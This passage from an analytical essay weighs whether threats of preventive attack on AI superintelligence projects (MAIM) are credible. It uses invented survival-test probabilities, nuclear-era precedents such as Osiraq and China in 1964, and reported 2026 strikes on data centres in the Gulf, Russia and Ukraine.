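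The threatener therefore has to act before the project succeeds, while it can still be stopped. An attack at that stage is preventive, and the threatener has to justify it with a forecast.

### How sure a state would have to be

The earlier survival test gives the condition under which a strike improves a state's chance of survival:

p > c / [1 − (1 − s)(1 − c)]

Here p is the danger if the state does nothing, s is the chance that a strike ends that danger, and c is the risk that the strike gets the state destroyed. If a strike cannot end the danger, s is zero, the expression in brackets reduces to c, and the condition becomes p > 1, which no probability can meet. Such a strike would only add the risk of retaliation to the danger the state already faces, so even great fear for its survival gives the state no reason to launch one.

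For attacks that might work, the required certainty varies widely. The values of s and c below are invented.

| Action | Chance it ends the danger (s) | Chance it gets the attacker destroyed (c) | Danger needed to justify it (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 5% | 15% |
| Effective strike | 70% | 40% | 49% |
| Doubtful strike, nuclear reply likely | 20% | 70% | 92% |
| Strike that cannot work | 0% | Any risk | Never justified |

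The attacker's survival is at stake in every row. The doubtful strike is hard to justify even with better odds. Raising its chance of success to 70%, or cutting its risk of destruction to 40%, would still leave the threshold at about 77%.

The value of c depends on how the target would respond, so the target has a credibility problem of its own, which Karl Mueller discusses in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. A builder could threaten to destroy the attacker's AI projects in return, but a country that is losing the race might gladly give up its own weaker projects to destroy the builder's. The builder could threaten something worse, such as a nuclear attack, but its rival may doubt that it would go that far over computers. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that the United States might pre-commit to "massive retaliation" against anyone who attacked its AI projects. That would revive Dulles's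 policy to defend data centres on American soil, which are worth more to Washington than Quemoy was but much less than an American city.

Doubts about the builder's reply lower c and make the original threat easier to believe. They don't lower it to zero, and Mueller thinks the American and Chinese nuclear arsenals both do much to discourage large attacks. A small enough attack would carry little or no nuclear risk, but nobody can know in advance how small it would have to be.

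*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. It allows for an exception if the rival's AI systems were evidently in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Leaders might then accept a risk of nuclear war, as Kennedy did over the Soviet missiles in Cuba. The exception fits the survival test, since clear evidence would raise p. But Kennedy could try a blockade first, and everyone recognised that the missiles he wanted removed were weapons.

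The state with the most to fear may not be the most likely to attack. *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* compares three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work. It finds that war is unlikely overall, but that a preventive attack is relatively more likely as a way to keep a monopoly on AGI than as a way to prevent one. One possible reason is that a country with a monopoly could attack with a better chance of success and less fear of retaliation. If so, a state's decision to attack may depend more on its ability than on its desperation.

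### Revenge, reputation and automatic launch

The survival test seems to rule out too many threats. Almost everyone in 1954 believed that the United States would answer a nuclear attack on its own cities, yet s is zero in that case too, because firing back will not restore a country that has already been destroyed.

The test allows for this belief. If a country is certain to be lost, p is 1 and it will not survive whether it fires or not. Holding back cannot save it, so any other motive can decide whether it fires, including anger, a sense of justice or orders given years before.

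Superintelligence would rarely leave a state with nothing to lose by attacking. Before the project succeeds, disaster is not yet certain, so the state still has something to lose. After it succeeds, a dominated country might lose its independence, but its people would still be alive, and a nuclear attack on the dominant power would endanger them. Leaders might prefer that risk to submission, and some peoples have fought on in hopeless wars. Still, a threat of revenge is more credible from the survivors of a nuclear attack than from a government that could surrender and keep its cities. If an uncontrolled AI were killing everyone, its builder would be dying too, and revenge on the builder would achieve nothing.

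Reputation is a weaker motive. A state might carry out a useless attack so that other countries would believe its later threats, but if its survival depends on this one contest, it may make no later threats. Press found that leaders judge a threat by present power and interests rather than past conduct, which suggests that a reputation for firmness would help it little.

A government could also give up its choice over whether to attack. It could give military commanders standing orders to attack if they lost contact with the capital, or build a system that attacked without human approval. Mueller mentions the extreme case, the "doomsday machine" imagined by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, which would retaliate automatically. Such a machine would make a threat very credible because nobody could reconsider before it retaliated.

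An automatic response would suit AI badly, though. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but an intelligence recursion might look like ordinary work at a software company. With the invented error rates used earlier, about 70% of alarms about a recursion would be false, so most automatic responses would start a war over a false alarm. A rival that understood this would doubt that any government had really switched such a system on.

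### Whether an attack could stop the project

The argument so far takes s as given, but its value is one of the main points of dispute about MAIM. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raised an early objection in a 2025 RAND commentary, and Mazarr repeated it in 2026. He writes that neither the United States nor China could hit "hundreds of AI-related targets" in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. On this view the threat fails regardless of the stakes, because the threatener either can't carry it out or would have to start a nuclear war to do so.

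Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the most advanced AI depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware in a limited number of data centres, which are too large and give off too much heat to be easily put underground. They add that most AI companies have lax security, and that powerful states could block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years. Protecting all of this would take time and money that a company needs for the race.

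The two sides are partly talking about different targets. Wrecking a country's whole AI industry would probably require hitting hundreds of sites, as Mazarr says. Stopping only the project closest to superintelligence might require hitting far fewer. But the owner could then move the work to its remaining sites, so the attacker might gain only a pause. Wildeford and Delaney expect builders to do this, and add that new methods of spreading the work over many locations are making single sites less important.

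Some evidence comes from Iran's drone attack of March 2026, which damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* explains that Amazon had designed each regional group of sites to survive the loss of one, not of several at once. By September, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026), the company had still not restored the Bahrain facility or one of its zones in the Emirates, but customers had moved their work to other regions, so much of the computing continued. Banking software is easier to move than a huge training run, however, so the attack is weaker evidence about what would happen to a superintelligence project.

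Covert sabotage may slow a rival's AI project without stopping it. In MIRI's essay on MAIM, David Abecassis observes that developers track a model closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to an earlier saved version. He adds that even Stuxnet, the computer worm famous for damaging Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of the machines it could have reached. In the role-playing exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both but stopped neither. He admits that a few such exercises prove little, but their results fit his technical argument.

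### What a delay is worth

Suppose, for illustration, that a country's stock of AI computers doubles every year. An attack that destroys a share x of them then undoes

log₂[1 / (1 − x)]

years of growth. Destroying 11% costs the country two months, destroying half costs it a year, and destroying 90% costs it a little over three years. The owner might recover faster, since its engineers would still know what they had learned, or more slowly if nobody would sell it new chips.

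A delay may be enough to prevent domination. Most recent estimates put China six to eight months behind the United States, so setting American projects back by that much could let China catch up, unless Washington set Chinese projects back by as much in return. A defender of MAIM, in a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's essay, adds that stealing a rival's model is arguably also sabotage, because it narrows the gap between the two countries.

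But a delay only postpones the danger that an AI escapes its builder's control, unless governments use the time to agree on limits or engineers use it to make AI safer. Stealing the model would make matters worse, because each of two countries would then have a system that it could lose control of. So s can be close to zero for this fear even when it is high for the other fear behind MAIM. Beijing may find it easier to convince Washington that it fears a loss of control, but this argument is weaker than it seemed earlier, because an attack would do less to remove that danger.

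The attacker could strike again whenever the project recovered. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists whether states can sabotage a project repeatedly as a question researchers still need to answer. If each attack is sure to work but delays the project by only one year, a state that needs three years to become safe by other means would have to attack three times. With a 40% risk of destruction each time, it has a 0.6³, or 22%, chance of surviving all three. Under the survival test, it would have to put the original danger above 78% to plan such a campaign, compared with 40% if one attack were enough. Three rounds of covert sabotage, each with a 5% risk of destruction, would leave it an 86% chance of survival.

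That comparison probably overstates the case for sabotage, because the victim would learn from each attempt and close the gap in its defences. An attack might also provoke the builder into moving the project to a secret military site and cutting back on safety checks. A state that faces a 50% danger and tries sabotage with the odds in the table raises its chance of survival from 50% to about 62%. If a failed attempt pushed the danger up to 80%, its chance of survival would instead be about 42%, lower than if it had left the project alone.

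### Projects built to survive an attack

A builder can lower s on purpose. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make its AI industry more resilient, so that it could ride out an attack, and develop ways of countering a rival's AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy draws on the measures that steadied the Cold War nuclear rivalry, and they do not present it as a plan to win the AI race or slow it down.

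A resilient American industry would lower s in a Chinese attacker's survival test. Defences against AI-enabled weapons would lower p in America's own test, since Washington would have less to fear from a Chinese success and less reason to attack first. Cutting s from 70% to 35% raises the required danger for the effective strike in the table from 49% to 66%. Cutting s to 10% raises it to 87%, and few governments would ever be that sure of the danger.

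Resilience does less to deter attacks that have little downside. Mueller notes in Kreps and colleagues' collection that a state has little reason not to try such an attack, even when it will probably fail. A computer attack with a 10% chance of ending the danger and a 1% risk of ruin is worth trying if the state otherwise faces more than about a 9% risk of ruin. A well-protected industry should therefore expect constant hacking and very few missile strikes.

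Protection is expensive, and its owner pays most of the cost in advance. Mueller adds that protecting some weak points may achieve little if the attacker can choose others, and that private companies may resist measures that make them less efficient. But spare capacity and thick walls work even if a rival doubts that their builder would act in a crisis, a doubt Dulles had to overcome.

Mazarr goes further and argues that MAIM gets the lesson of the Cold War backwards. Peace between the nuclear powers depended on neither side being able to gain from striking first, whereas under MAIM both sides would stand ready to do so. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while hiding, dispersing and defending their own and keeping the ability to retaliate. He concedes that the two governments trust each other too little for promises alone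 to be enough.

Hendrycks and Khoja, who defend MAIM, warn that rivals may regard a heavily protected project as a drastic escalation. If they are right about the stakes, a country that makes its project invulnerable takes away its rival's last means of stopping it. Defenses also take years to build, and a rival that sees them going up may attack before they are finished, which is a smaller-scale version of Fearon's commitment problem.

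According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, MAIM requires projects secure enough to keep terrorists from stealing the AI but insecure enough for foreign governments to watch and sabotage it. Staying within that narrow range for years would be hard, especially as attackers and defenders both get better AI. *Against racing to AGI* argues that if projects become too secure for sabotage and hacking to work, only missiles are left, and the regime becomes dangerously unstable. The threatener would then lose the most believable option in the table and keep the two that require much greater certainty.

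Governments could agree to leave their projects exposed, as MAIM's proponents have suggested. Mueller doubts that this would be easy for the United States, because its AI industry is large, contains much duplication, and is mostly privately owned.

### Whether a believed threat would deter

Even if an attack would work and the target knew it, the target might continue its project. Rehman and his co-authors, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, argue that a country that gives up AI development ends up about as badly off as one whose rival sabotages it, since both result in "loss of the program". A government that will lose the project if it obeys might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

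A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows the size of the problem. Let V be what the builder gains if the project succeeds, X what an attack costs it on top of losing the project, and m the chance that an attack comes and works. If stopping leaves the builder with nothing gained and nothing lost, it should stop only when

m > V / (V + X)

Set V at 100. The table shows how the result changes with X.

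| What the attack costs the builder besides the project (X) | Example | Chance of a successful attack needed to deter (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Some wasted investment | 95% |
| 100 | Heavy losses across the economy | 50% |
| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on its cities | 9% |

Suppose the builder is certain that its rival will strike, and the strike has a 70% chance of success. The threat is then fully credible. But 70% is less than 95%, so if the builder stands to lose little besides the project, it should keep going. To be deterred, the builder would have to stand to lose at least 43 beyond the project itself.

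The threatening state could add punishment to its threat, and MIRI's essay predicts that MAIM will drift in that direction. Abecassis thinks that delay alone is too weak a deterrent for a state that hopes to gain lasting security or fears permanent subjection, so the threatener will end up threatening things unrelated to AI. In the last row of the table, even a 9% chance of nuclear attack would be enough to deter the builder. But destroying the builder's cities would do little to stop a project that could continue elsewhere, and it would almost guarantee a nuclear reply, so it would raise c without raising s much. The builder can see this, and will doubt the nuclear threat for much the same reason that Kaufmann doubted Dulles's.

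Dulles could also hope that a tiny chance of nuclear war would deter, because the places in dispute were worth so little to the other side. A state threatening an AI project would lack that advantage. A builder that expects superintelligence to make it safe forever might value success almost as much as it fears nuclear war, and then a small chance of punishment would not deter it. The high stakes make the threatener more willing to strike, but they can also make the builder more willing to risk an attack.

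An article from the Lowy Institute takes this to its extreme, describing a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology may destroy them but race anyway, because each is more afraid that the other will finish first. That conclusion follows only if finishing second means certain ruin, which Fearon's and Mazarr's arguments give good reason to doubt. It also assumes that neither country can restrain the other. MAIM is meant to restrain both, and *Against racing to AGI* points out that mutual deterrence would slow the two projects together. A country that expected its rival to stop too would give up much less by stopping.

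Hendrycks and Khoja's more practical reply is to aim the threat at especially dangerous methods, above all an intelligence recursion, and leave ordinary AI development alone. A country could then obey without giving up its whole programme. Suppose the recursion is worth 20 to the builder and its ordinary AI industry is worth 100, and a successful attack would destroy both. The builder should stop if the chance of a successful attack is above 17%, which is far easier to achieve than 95%.

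This is the best answer to Rehman's objection, but it depends on two further assumptions. The builder must believe that it will be left in peace if it holds back, although its rival would still be watching for signs of cheating and might be mistaken. It must also regard the recursion as a modest gain, although the whole case for attacking rests on the claim that a recursion could let its owner dominate the world. A country that wants only prosperity and safety might well put the value at 20, but the country the threatener most needs to stop is one bent on supremacy, which would value it more highly.

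Leaders may also be more cautious than these calculations imply. Abecassis accepts that a government might decline a good gamble if it was likely to lose a huge investment or start a war. Private investors could be more cautious still, because a company would collect only part of the national gain from superintelligence but could lose everything it had spent on the data centre. If a foreign power had credibly threatened to wreck the project, investors might refuse to fund it, and their government would have to pay for it to go ahead.

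Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that MAIM would be useful even against a builder that ignored every threat. The builder would have to spend money on protection instead of research, which would slow it down, and its refusal to negotiate would give its rivals grounds for "sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any state that foresaw all this would press on. Their claim about delay is reasonable. But if sabotage had already failed against a well-defended project, the remaining steps would be punishment that did not stop the project or missile attacks with a doubtful chance of success. A determined builder has most reason to disbelieve these threats.

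## What have states done when they claimed their survival was at stake?

No state has attacked a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. The closest precedent is how states responded when an enemy was building nuclear weapons. A rival's first bomb also threatened a large shift in power at an uncertain date, and an attack could help only if it came early. Mazarr notes that great powers facing such a shift have sometimes started preventive wars.

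In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen occasions between 1941 and about 2012 on which states targeted the nuclear facilities or materials of countries without nuclear weapons. Most, such as the Allied raids on a heavy-water plant in occupied Norway, came during wars that had begun for other reasons. In peacetime, governments have considered such attacks more often than they have carried them out.

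| Threatener and target | Stakes | How the target could reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Future nuclear attack on American cities | A few atomic bombs and an army facing Western Europe | No attack |
| United States and China, 1963–64 | A hostile nuclear power in Asia | Conventional forces | No attack, and China tested a bomb |
| Soviet Union and China, 1969 | Border security and China's growing arsenal | A small nuclear arsenal and a huge army | Threats, then talks |
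| Israel and Iraq, 1981 | Israel's survival | Conventional forces, busy fighting Iran | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| India and Pakistan, 1982–87 | A nuclear-armed enemy next door | Conventional war, including raids on Indian nuclear plants | No attack |
| United States and North Korea, 1994 | The spread of nuclear weapons and the safety of allies | Artillery within range of Seoul | A negotiated freeze |
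| Israel and Syria, 2007 | Israel made no public claim | Missiles, but no nuclear weapons | Israel destroyed the reactor |
| Israel, the United States and Iran, 2025 | Israel's survival | Missiles, but no nuclear weapons | Damage to nuclear sites, and missile attacks on Israel |

### Attacks that governments rejected

The American debate about attacking the Soviet Union is probably the most instructive case, because the danger was mortal and the United States had a large advantage. After the first Soviet test in August 1949, American planners could foresee a time when Moscow could destroy their cities. Marc Trachtenberg's *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988) shows that some officials seriously considered fighting before then. In 1950 the Air Force suspended the head of its Air War College, who had told a reporter that he could destroy the Soviet bomb sites in a week if given the order. In a September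 1953 memorandum to Dulles, President Eisenhower wondered whether duty to future generations might require the United States to start a war at the best available moment.

Eisenhower decided against preventive war. The policy that replaced NSC 162/2 in January 1955 rejected it, although the draft had called the communist challenge a greater peril than any the country had ever faced. Officials had several reasons to hold back. They expected the Soviet army to overrun much of Western Europe, they could not be sure of finding every Soviet bomb, and many of them thought a surprise attack was immoral. The United States chose to wait even though it was much stronger than the Soviet Union and its government sincerely believed it faced the worst danger in its history.

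Defenders of MAIM can point out that Washington expected to keep a powerful arsenal after the Soviet Union built its own, so it could hope to deter a nuclear-armed Moscow. A rival's superintelligence that could disable missiles would take that option away.

China's programme was an easier target. Fuhrmann writes that Kennedy seriously considered using force against it, and that the options included tactical nuclear weapons and Taiwanese saboteurs. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstruct the planning in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether Khrushchev would act against the Chinese programme or accept American action, but Khrushchev showed no interest. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than attack without provocation, and China tested one the next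 month.

China could not have retaliated with nuclear weapons, and its quarrel with Moscow made Soviet help doubtful. The United States still did not attack China's nuclear program, partly because State Department analysts, after closer study, doubted that a few Chinese bombs would change much. They seem to have been right, since Nixon visited Beijing less than eight years after China's first nuclear test.

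In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened China, which did have nuclear weapons. After deadly border clashes in March, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official in August how the United States would react to a Soviet strike on Chinese nuclear sites. Chinese leaders took the danger seriously enough to disperse from Beijing in October and put their forces on alert, and they agreed to border talks. Downes and Glaser list this as the second of two Soviet threats and judge it a plausible success. Soviet survival was hardly at stake, so the case shows that a threat against a nuclear programme can be believable without existential stakes, at least when the threatener has massed troops on the border.

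The United States came close to attacking North Korea in 1994 to stop its nuclear programme. William Perry, then defence secretary, later said that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". A diplomatic agreement ended the crisis for a time. Fuhrmann thinks the United States held back partly because of the likely military losses. North Korea could have inflicted many of those losses with conventional artillery alone.

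### Attacks that went ahead

Israel destroyed Iraq's Osiraq reactor in an air raid in June 1981. Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that if Israel had let Saddam Hussein build his bombs, "this country and this people would have been lost". The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not strike back. Scholars still argue about how much safer the raid made Israel, since Iraq went on to pursue a bomb in secret by enriching uranium. American bombers left some Iraqi nuclear sites untouched in 1991, partly because Washington did not know about them.

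In 2007 Israel and the United States both considered bombing a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar, and only Israel did it. Israel's prime minister, Ehud Olmert, had first asked George W. Bush to destroy it. Bush later wrote that the Air Force could have done so easily, but he declined because an unannounced attack on a sovereign country would have "severe blowback". The United States had the stronger air force and less to fear from Syria, so ability does not explain the difference. Israel had much more at stake, which supports the view that threatened states are more willing to attack than safer ones.

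A state may wait years to act after saying that it cannot wait, as Israel did with Iran. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in March 2012 that "none of us can afford to wait much longer". A few months earlier, the head of Israel's foreign intelligence service had said that a nuclear-armed Iran would not necessarily threaten Israel's existence. Israel did not begin its air campaign against Iran's nuclear programme until 13 June 2025, when Netanyahu said its purpose was to roll back a threat to Israel's "very survival". Iran responded with hundreds of ballistic missiles, which killed about 30 people in Israel. American bombers hit three nuclear sites on 22 June, Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. President Trump said the sites had been obliterated. An early American intelligence assessment was that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear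 programme by months, and the Pentagon later estimated the delay at up to two years.

Eight months after the ceasefire, the two countries attacked again. Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and that Iran fired drones and missiles at several Gulf states in response. According to *Drones Hit Persian Gulf Data Centers*, an AI system helped American forces select more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The war was much wider than a raid on one programme. Iran also closed the Strait of Hormuz, a step Fuhrmann had listed in 2012 among the consequences that might deter an American attack.

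The earlier survival test suggests caution about using these attacks as evidence. Suppose a strike on Iran had a 70% chance of ending the danger and only a 1% chance of getting Israel destroyed. The test would then justify attacking if the danger to Israel's existence was above

0.01 / [1 − (0.3 × 0.99)] ≈ 1.4%

The figure was 49% for the strike on a nuclear power considered earlier, which had the same chance of success but a 40% risk of destruction. A state that attacks Iran may therefore believe its survival is in serious danger, or it may think the danger is only possible and the attack fairly safe. Its decision is weak evidence of what it would do if an attack could lead to the destruction of its own cities.

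### Whether nuclear weapons protect the target

These cases seem to show that states attack only when the target cannot answer with nuclear weapons. Even then they sometimes hold back, as the United States did with China in 1964 and India did with Pakistan. Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta but called it off at the last minute. India held back partly because it feared international condemnation. Pakistan had also considered attacking Indian nuclear installations.

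There are exceptions to the main pattern. In 1991 Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel's Dimona nuclear complex and missed, at a time when Israel almost certainly had nuclear weapons. Iran fired at Israel in 2025, and Ukraine has bombed Russian territory for years. These cases fit the survival test, because all three countries were already under heavy attack and their strikes added less to the danger they faced than they would have in peacetime. But a missile strike on an American or Chinese AI project would be closer to starting a war by attacking a nuclear power's weapons programme, which none of the three did.

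The best-known statistical study, Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), covers every case between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The study found that states were more likely to do so when they thought the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively, and that the prospect of military retaliation or condemnation did not deter them. They were also more likely to do so when the two states had a history of violent conflict (coefficient 2.845, standard error 1.006). If there were no real effect, a result that strong would occur by chance only about once in 200 times. Another team reproduced these figures from the original data and code in 2020, which confirms the calculation but does not check how Fuhrmann and Kreps classified the cases.

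Their result is good evidence that a sense of threat drives governments towards attack, but weaker evidence that retaliation does not matter. The data group actual attacks with attacks that were only considered, so they can show what makes a government think of bombing more easily than what changes its mind. Most of the targets also had no nuclear weapons yet, so the retaliation in question was usually conventional.

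The target's form of government also mattered. Fuhrmann observed in his later survey that every strike on a non-nuclear state's programme had hit a non-democracy. He suggests that attackers expect autocrats to behave less predictably once they have the bomb. If governments judge AI projects the same way, Washington may find a Chinese project more alarming than a similar British one. The record provides less evidence of how Beijing would judge an American project.

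The most relevant cases, in which a state considered attacking a nuclear-armed rival's facilities, are very few. Fuhrmann names three in which the state held back. The United States considered attacking the Soviet Union's facilities, the Soviet Union considered attacking China's, and Libya considered attacking Israel's after the Osiraq raid. Even if each episode had a 50% chance of ending in attack, all three would end peacefully 12.5% of the time. If the chance were one in three, they would do so about 30% of the time. Libya also could not find a partner for its raid, so Israel's arsenal may have had little to do with Libya's restraint.

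States use less violent methods more freely. Inkstick's *The long history of assassinating nuclear scientists* describes a dataset in which at least four countries captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. Horschig's *Replication Data for: Turning a Blind Eye* introduces a dataset of preventive attacks from 1942 to 2023 and finds they have generally become more common, though few governments openly admit to them. This record makes threats of covert sabotage against AI projects easier to believe.

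### What the targets believed

Most of this evidence concerns what threatening states did, but credibility depends on what their targets expected. Israel raided Iraq and Syria without a public ultimatum, and did not admit to the Syrian raid until 2018. The raids show that Israel was willing to attack, but not that Iraq or Syria had expected it to.

Iran's actions are better evidence that a threatened state believed the threat. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain near Qom, which would have been a strange expense if it thought Israel and the United States were bluffing. It apparently believed an attack was possible and chose the site accordingly, but it kept enriching uranium.

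In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro explain when a preventive threat should work. As in Fearon's model, the threat is believable if the coming shift in power outweighs the cost of war. If the target also expects its rival to notice a weapons programme, it does not start one and there is no war. But if the rival cannot reliably tell whether the target has a programme, the target may gamble on secrecy, or the rival may attack a programme that does not exist. In their main example, the United States invaded Iraq in 2003 and found no active nuclear weapons programme.

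When a preventive threat works, there is no attack, so the success is easy to miss. Libya gave up its secret weapons programme in December 2003, months after the invasion of Iraq, and some people think it did so because it feared being invaded too. Others point out that talks had begun earlier and that Libya wanted an end to sanctions. Other governments may have dropped the idea of a nuclear bomb before anyone outside heard of it. The known cases therefore probably understate how often preventive threats have worked, though nobody can tell by how much.

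For AI, one of Debs and Monteiro's two conditions favors an attack and the other weighs against it. The shift in power might be larger than any the bomb produced, but a war between the United States and China would also do far more damage than a raid on Iraq. An intelligence recursion may also be much harder to see than a reactor, which makes both secret attempts and mistaken attacks more likely.

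Burdette and Demelash applied similar reasoning directly to AI in a May 2025 working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. RAND published the later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*. Burdette and Demelash think the pressure to attack depends on the expected shift in power, how well the available kinds of attack would work, what the attacker would lose by using them, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is coming anyway. According to passages quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, the danger is greatest when leaders expect explosive growth, decisive military advantages and a lasting reward for being first.

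Even then, Burdette and Demelash add two conditions. Leaders must think that force can prevent the shift, and that they can avoid a general war "that could guarantee the same fate". These conditions match the chance of success and the risk of destruction in the survival test, but without numbers. In the nuclear record, states attacked several times when both looked favourable, but none accepted a high risk of nuclear retaliation to prevent a future danger. RAND's summary, reproduced in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, says uncertainty about AI could strengthen the pressure to act or discourage leaders from taking great risks. The American decisions of 1954 and 1964 are examples of the second effect.

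### Russia's warnings over Ukraine

Since 2022, Russia's threats have tested whether a state becomes more believable when it says its existence is in danger. When Vladimir Putin announced the invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, he called Western policy "a matter of life and death" for Russia and a threat to the state's existence. He warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences unlike any they had seen. Three days later he put Russia's nuclear forces on higher alert. In September, shortly before annexing four Ukrainian regions, he promised to defend Russian territory with all available means and said this was not a bluff.

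Western governments kept arming Ukraine, but gradually. They sent guided rocket artillery in 2022, promised modern tanks and delivered British cruise missiles in 2023, and supplied F-16 fighters in 2024. In November 2024 the United States let Ukraine fire American ballistic missiles at targets deep inside Russia. Within days, Russia published its lower threshold for nuclear use and fired a new intermediate-range missile, without a nuclear warhead, at the city of Dnipro.

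Ukraine tested the warnings more directly. It retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, six weeks after Moscow declared it Russian. It sent troops into Russia's Kursk region in August 2024. In June 2025 its drones destroyed strategic bombers at bases deep inside Russia, even though Russian policy listed attacks that would disrupt Russia's nuclear forces as possible grounds for nuclear use. Russia responded with conventional weapons each time.

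Western leaders still held back where they thought the danger was greatest. No NATO government sent combat units to fight Russia or tried to impose a no-fly zone over Ukraine. President Biden said in March 2022 that a direct clash between NATO and Russia would be World War III. He withheld longer-range missiles from Ukraine for more than a year, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, refused to send Taurus cruise missiles at all.

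It is hard to say how much of this restraint the warnings produced. American presidents avoided fighting Soviet troops throughout the Cold War, and Russia's nuclear arsenal would have made Biden cautious even without the warnings. But officials took the danger seriously. Bob Woodward reports in *War* (2024) that American intelligence agencies at one point in the autumn of 2022 put the chance of Russia using a tactical nuclear weapon at 50%, up from 5% and then 10%. They worried that a Russian army near Kherson might collapse. Putin had already called the stakes existential in February, so the new estimate reflected events on the battlefield as well as his statements.

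The episode suggests that outsiders compare a claim about survival with what they can see. Nobody in Washington thought a shipment of tanks would end the Russian state, so the claim did not make a nuclear response to the tanks believable. A state that objects to a rival's AI project would face the same difficulty if it described every new model or data centre as a threat to its survival. The rival would probably believe the state more readily if it could see the state's position getting worse, as the Americans could see Russia's in 2022. Russia's case is an imperfect guide because Putin could end the danger he described by stopping the war, and a state threatened by superintelligence might have no such choice.

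### Data centres in wartime

In 2026, Iran attacked Amazon data centres in the Gulf. *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) reports that these are believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in a conflict. An Iranian news agency said that Iran had hit the Bahrain site to learn what part such centres played in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. The American military does run some of its computing on Amazon's cloud. The United States was already bombing Iran, so no later American action stands out as a reply to these strikes.

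The exchange between Russia and Ukraine is more useful because one side has nuclear weapons and the targets included AI computers. Russia struck first. *Russia bombs Ukrainian data centers in latest escalation* (Tom's Hardware) describes a drone attack on a data centre in Kyiv that killed four people in the area. Strikes on several data centres left about 100,000 households without internet. Russia claimed that Ukrainian military intelligence used the Kyiv centre.

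Ukraine answered by attacking Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. Its drones hit a data centre in the Ryazan region on 8 October 2026, and President Zelensky presented the strike as a response in kind, according to Meduza's *Russia called its strikes on Ukrainian data centers a ‘forced digital detox.’* (2026). The next strike hit Yandex's 63-megawatt site in Kaluga and put several of its modules completely out of service, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*. A third attack shut down a site in Vladimir, and Ukraine then hit a data centre under construction for Russia's largest bank, according to Mint's *Decoded*.

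UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes have set back the development of AI in Russia* reports that an investigation by the Russian science publication T-invariant found the attacks had stopped all three of Yandex's AI supercomputers. The sites cooled their servers with outside air, so soot from the fires got into the racks and caused short circuits. Cleaning could take up to six months, and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years because of sanctions. A Ukrainian outlet has reason to welcome such estimates, and nobody seems to have confirmed them independently. If they are roughly right, they support Hendrycks and Khoja's point that attacks cause longer delays when the attacker can also restrict the supply of chips.

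Vesti.bg's *Украински дронове парализираха „руския Google“*, citing the BBC, reports that Ukraine wanted to damage a source of money for Russia's war and force Moscow to spend resources on repairs. Slowing Russian AI was not Ukraine's declared aim.

Putin responded with more of the same kind of warfare. Meduza's *‘They started it. We’re responding.’ Putin warns Ukraine over strikes* (2026) quoted him as saying on 15 October, "They started it." The Moscow Times' *Putin Vows Retribution for Attacks on Russian Data Centers* (2026) reported that he said Russia was already retaliating. As of mid-October, Russia, a nuclear power, had not used a nuclear weapon even though it had lost its leading company's AI computers to foreign drones.

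That is some reason to think that an attack on a data centre carries less than the 40% risk of destruction in the earlier examples, and a lower risk would make such a threat easier to believe. But Russia had already been bombing Ukraine for more than four years, so it did not need to decide whether the attack justified a war. It also had no reason to think that losing Yandex's computers would determine its future. A government that believed it was months from superintelligence would value its data centres far more, and if they were attacked in peacetime, it would have many more ways to retaliate without using nuclear weapons than Russia had.

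## Would a state carry out the threat for an ally?

Israel bombed the Iraqi and Syrian reactors to protect itself. If the Japanese or Polish government feared a rival's superintelligence project, it could not easily attack the project alone and would probably have to hope that the United States would do it. France and the United States argued for years during the Cold War about whether allies should trust this kind of protection.

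### De Gaulle's doubt

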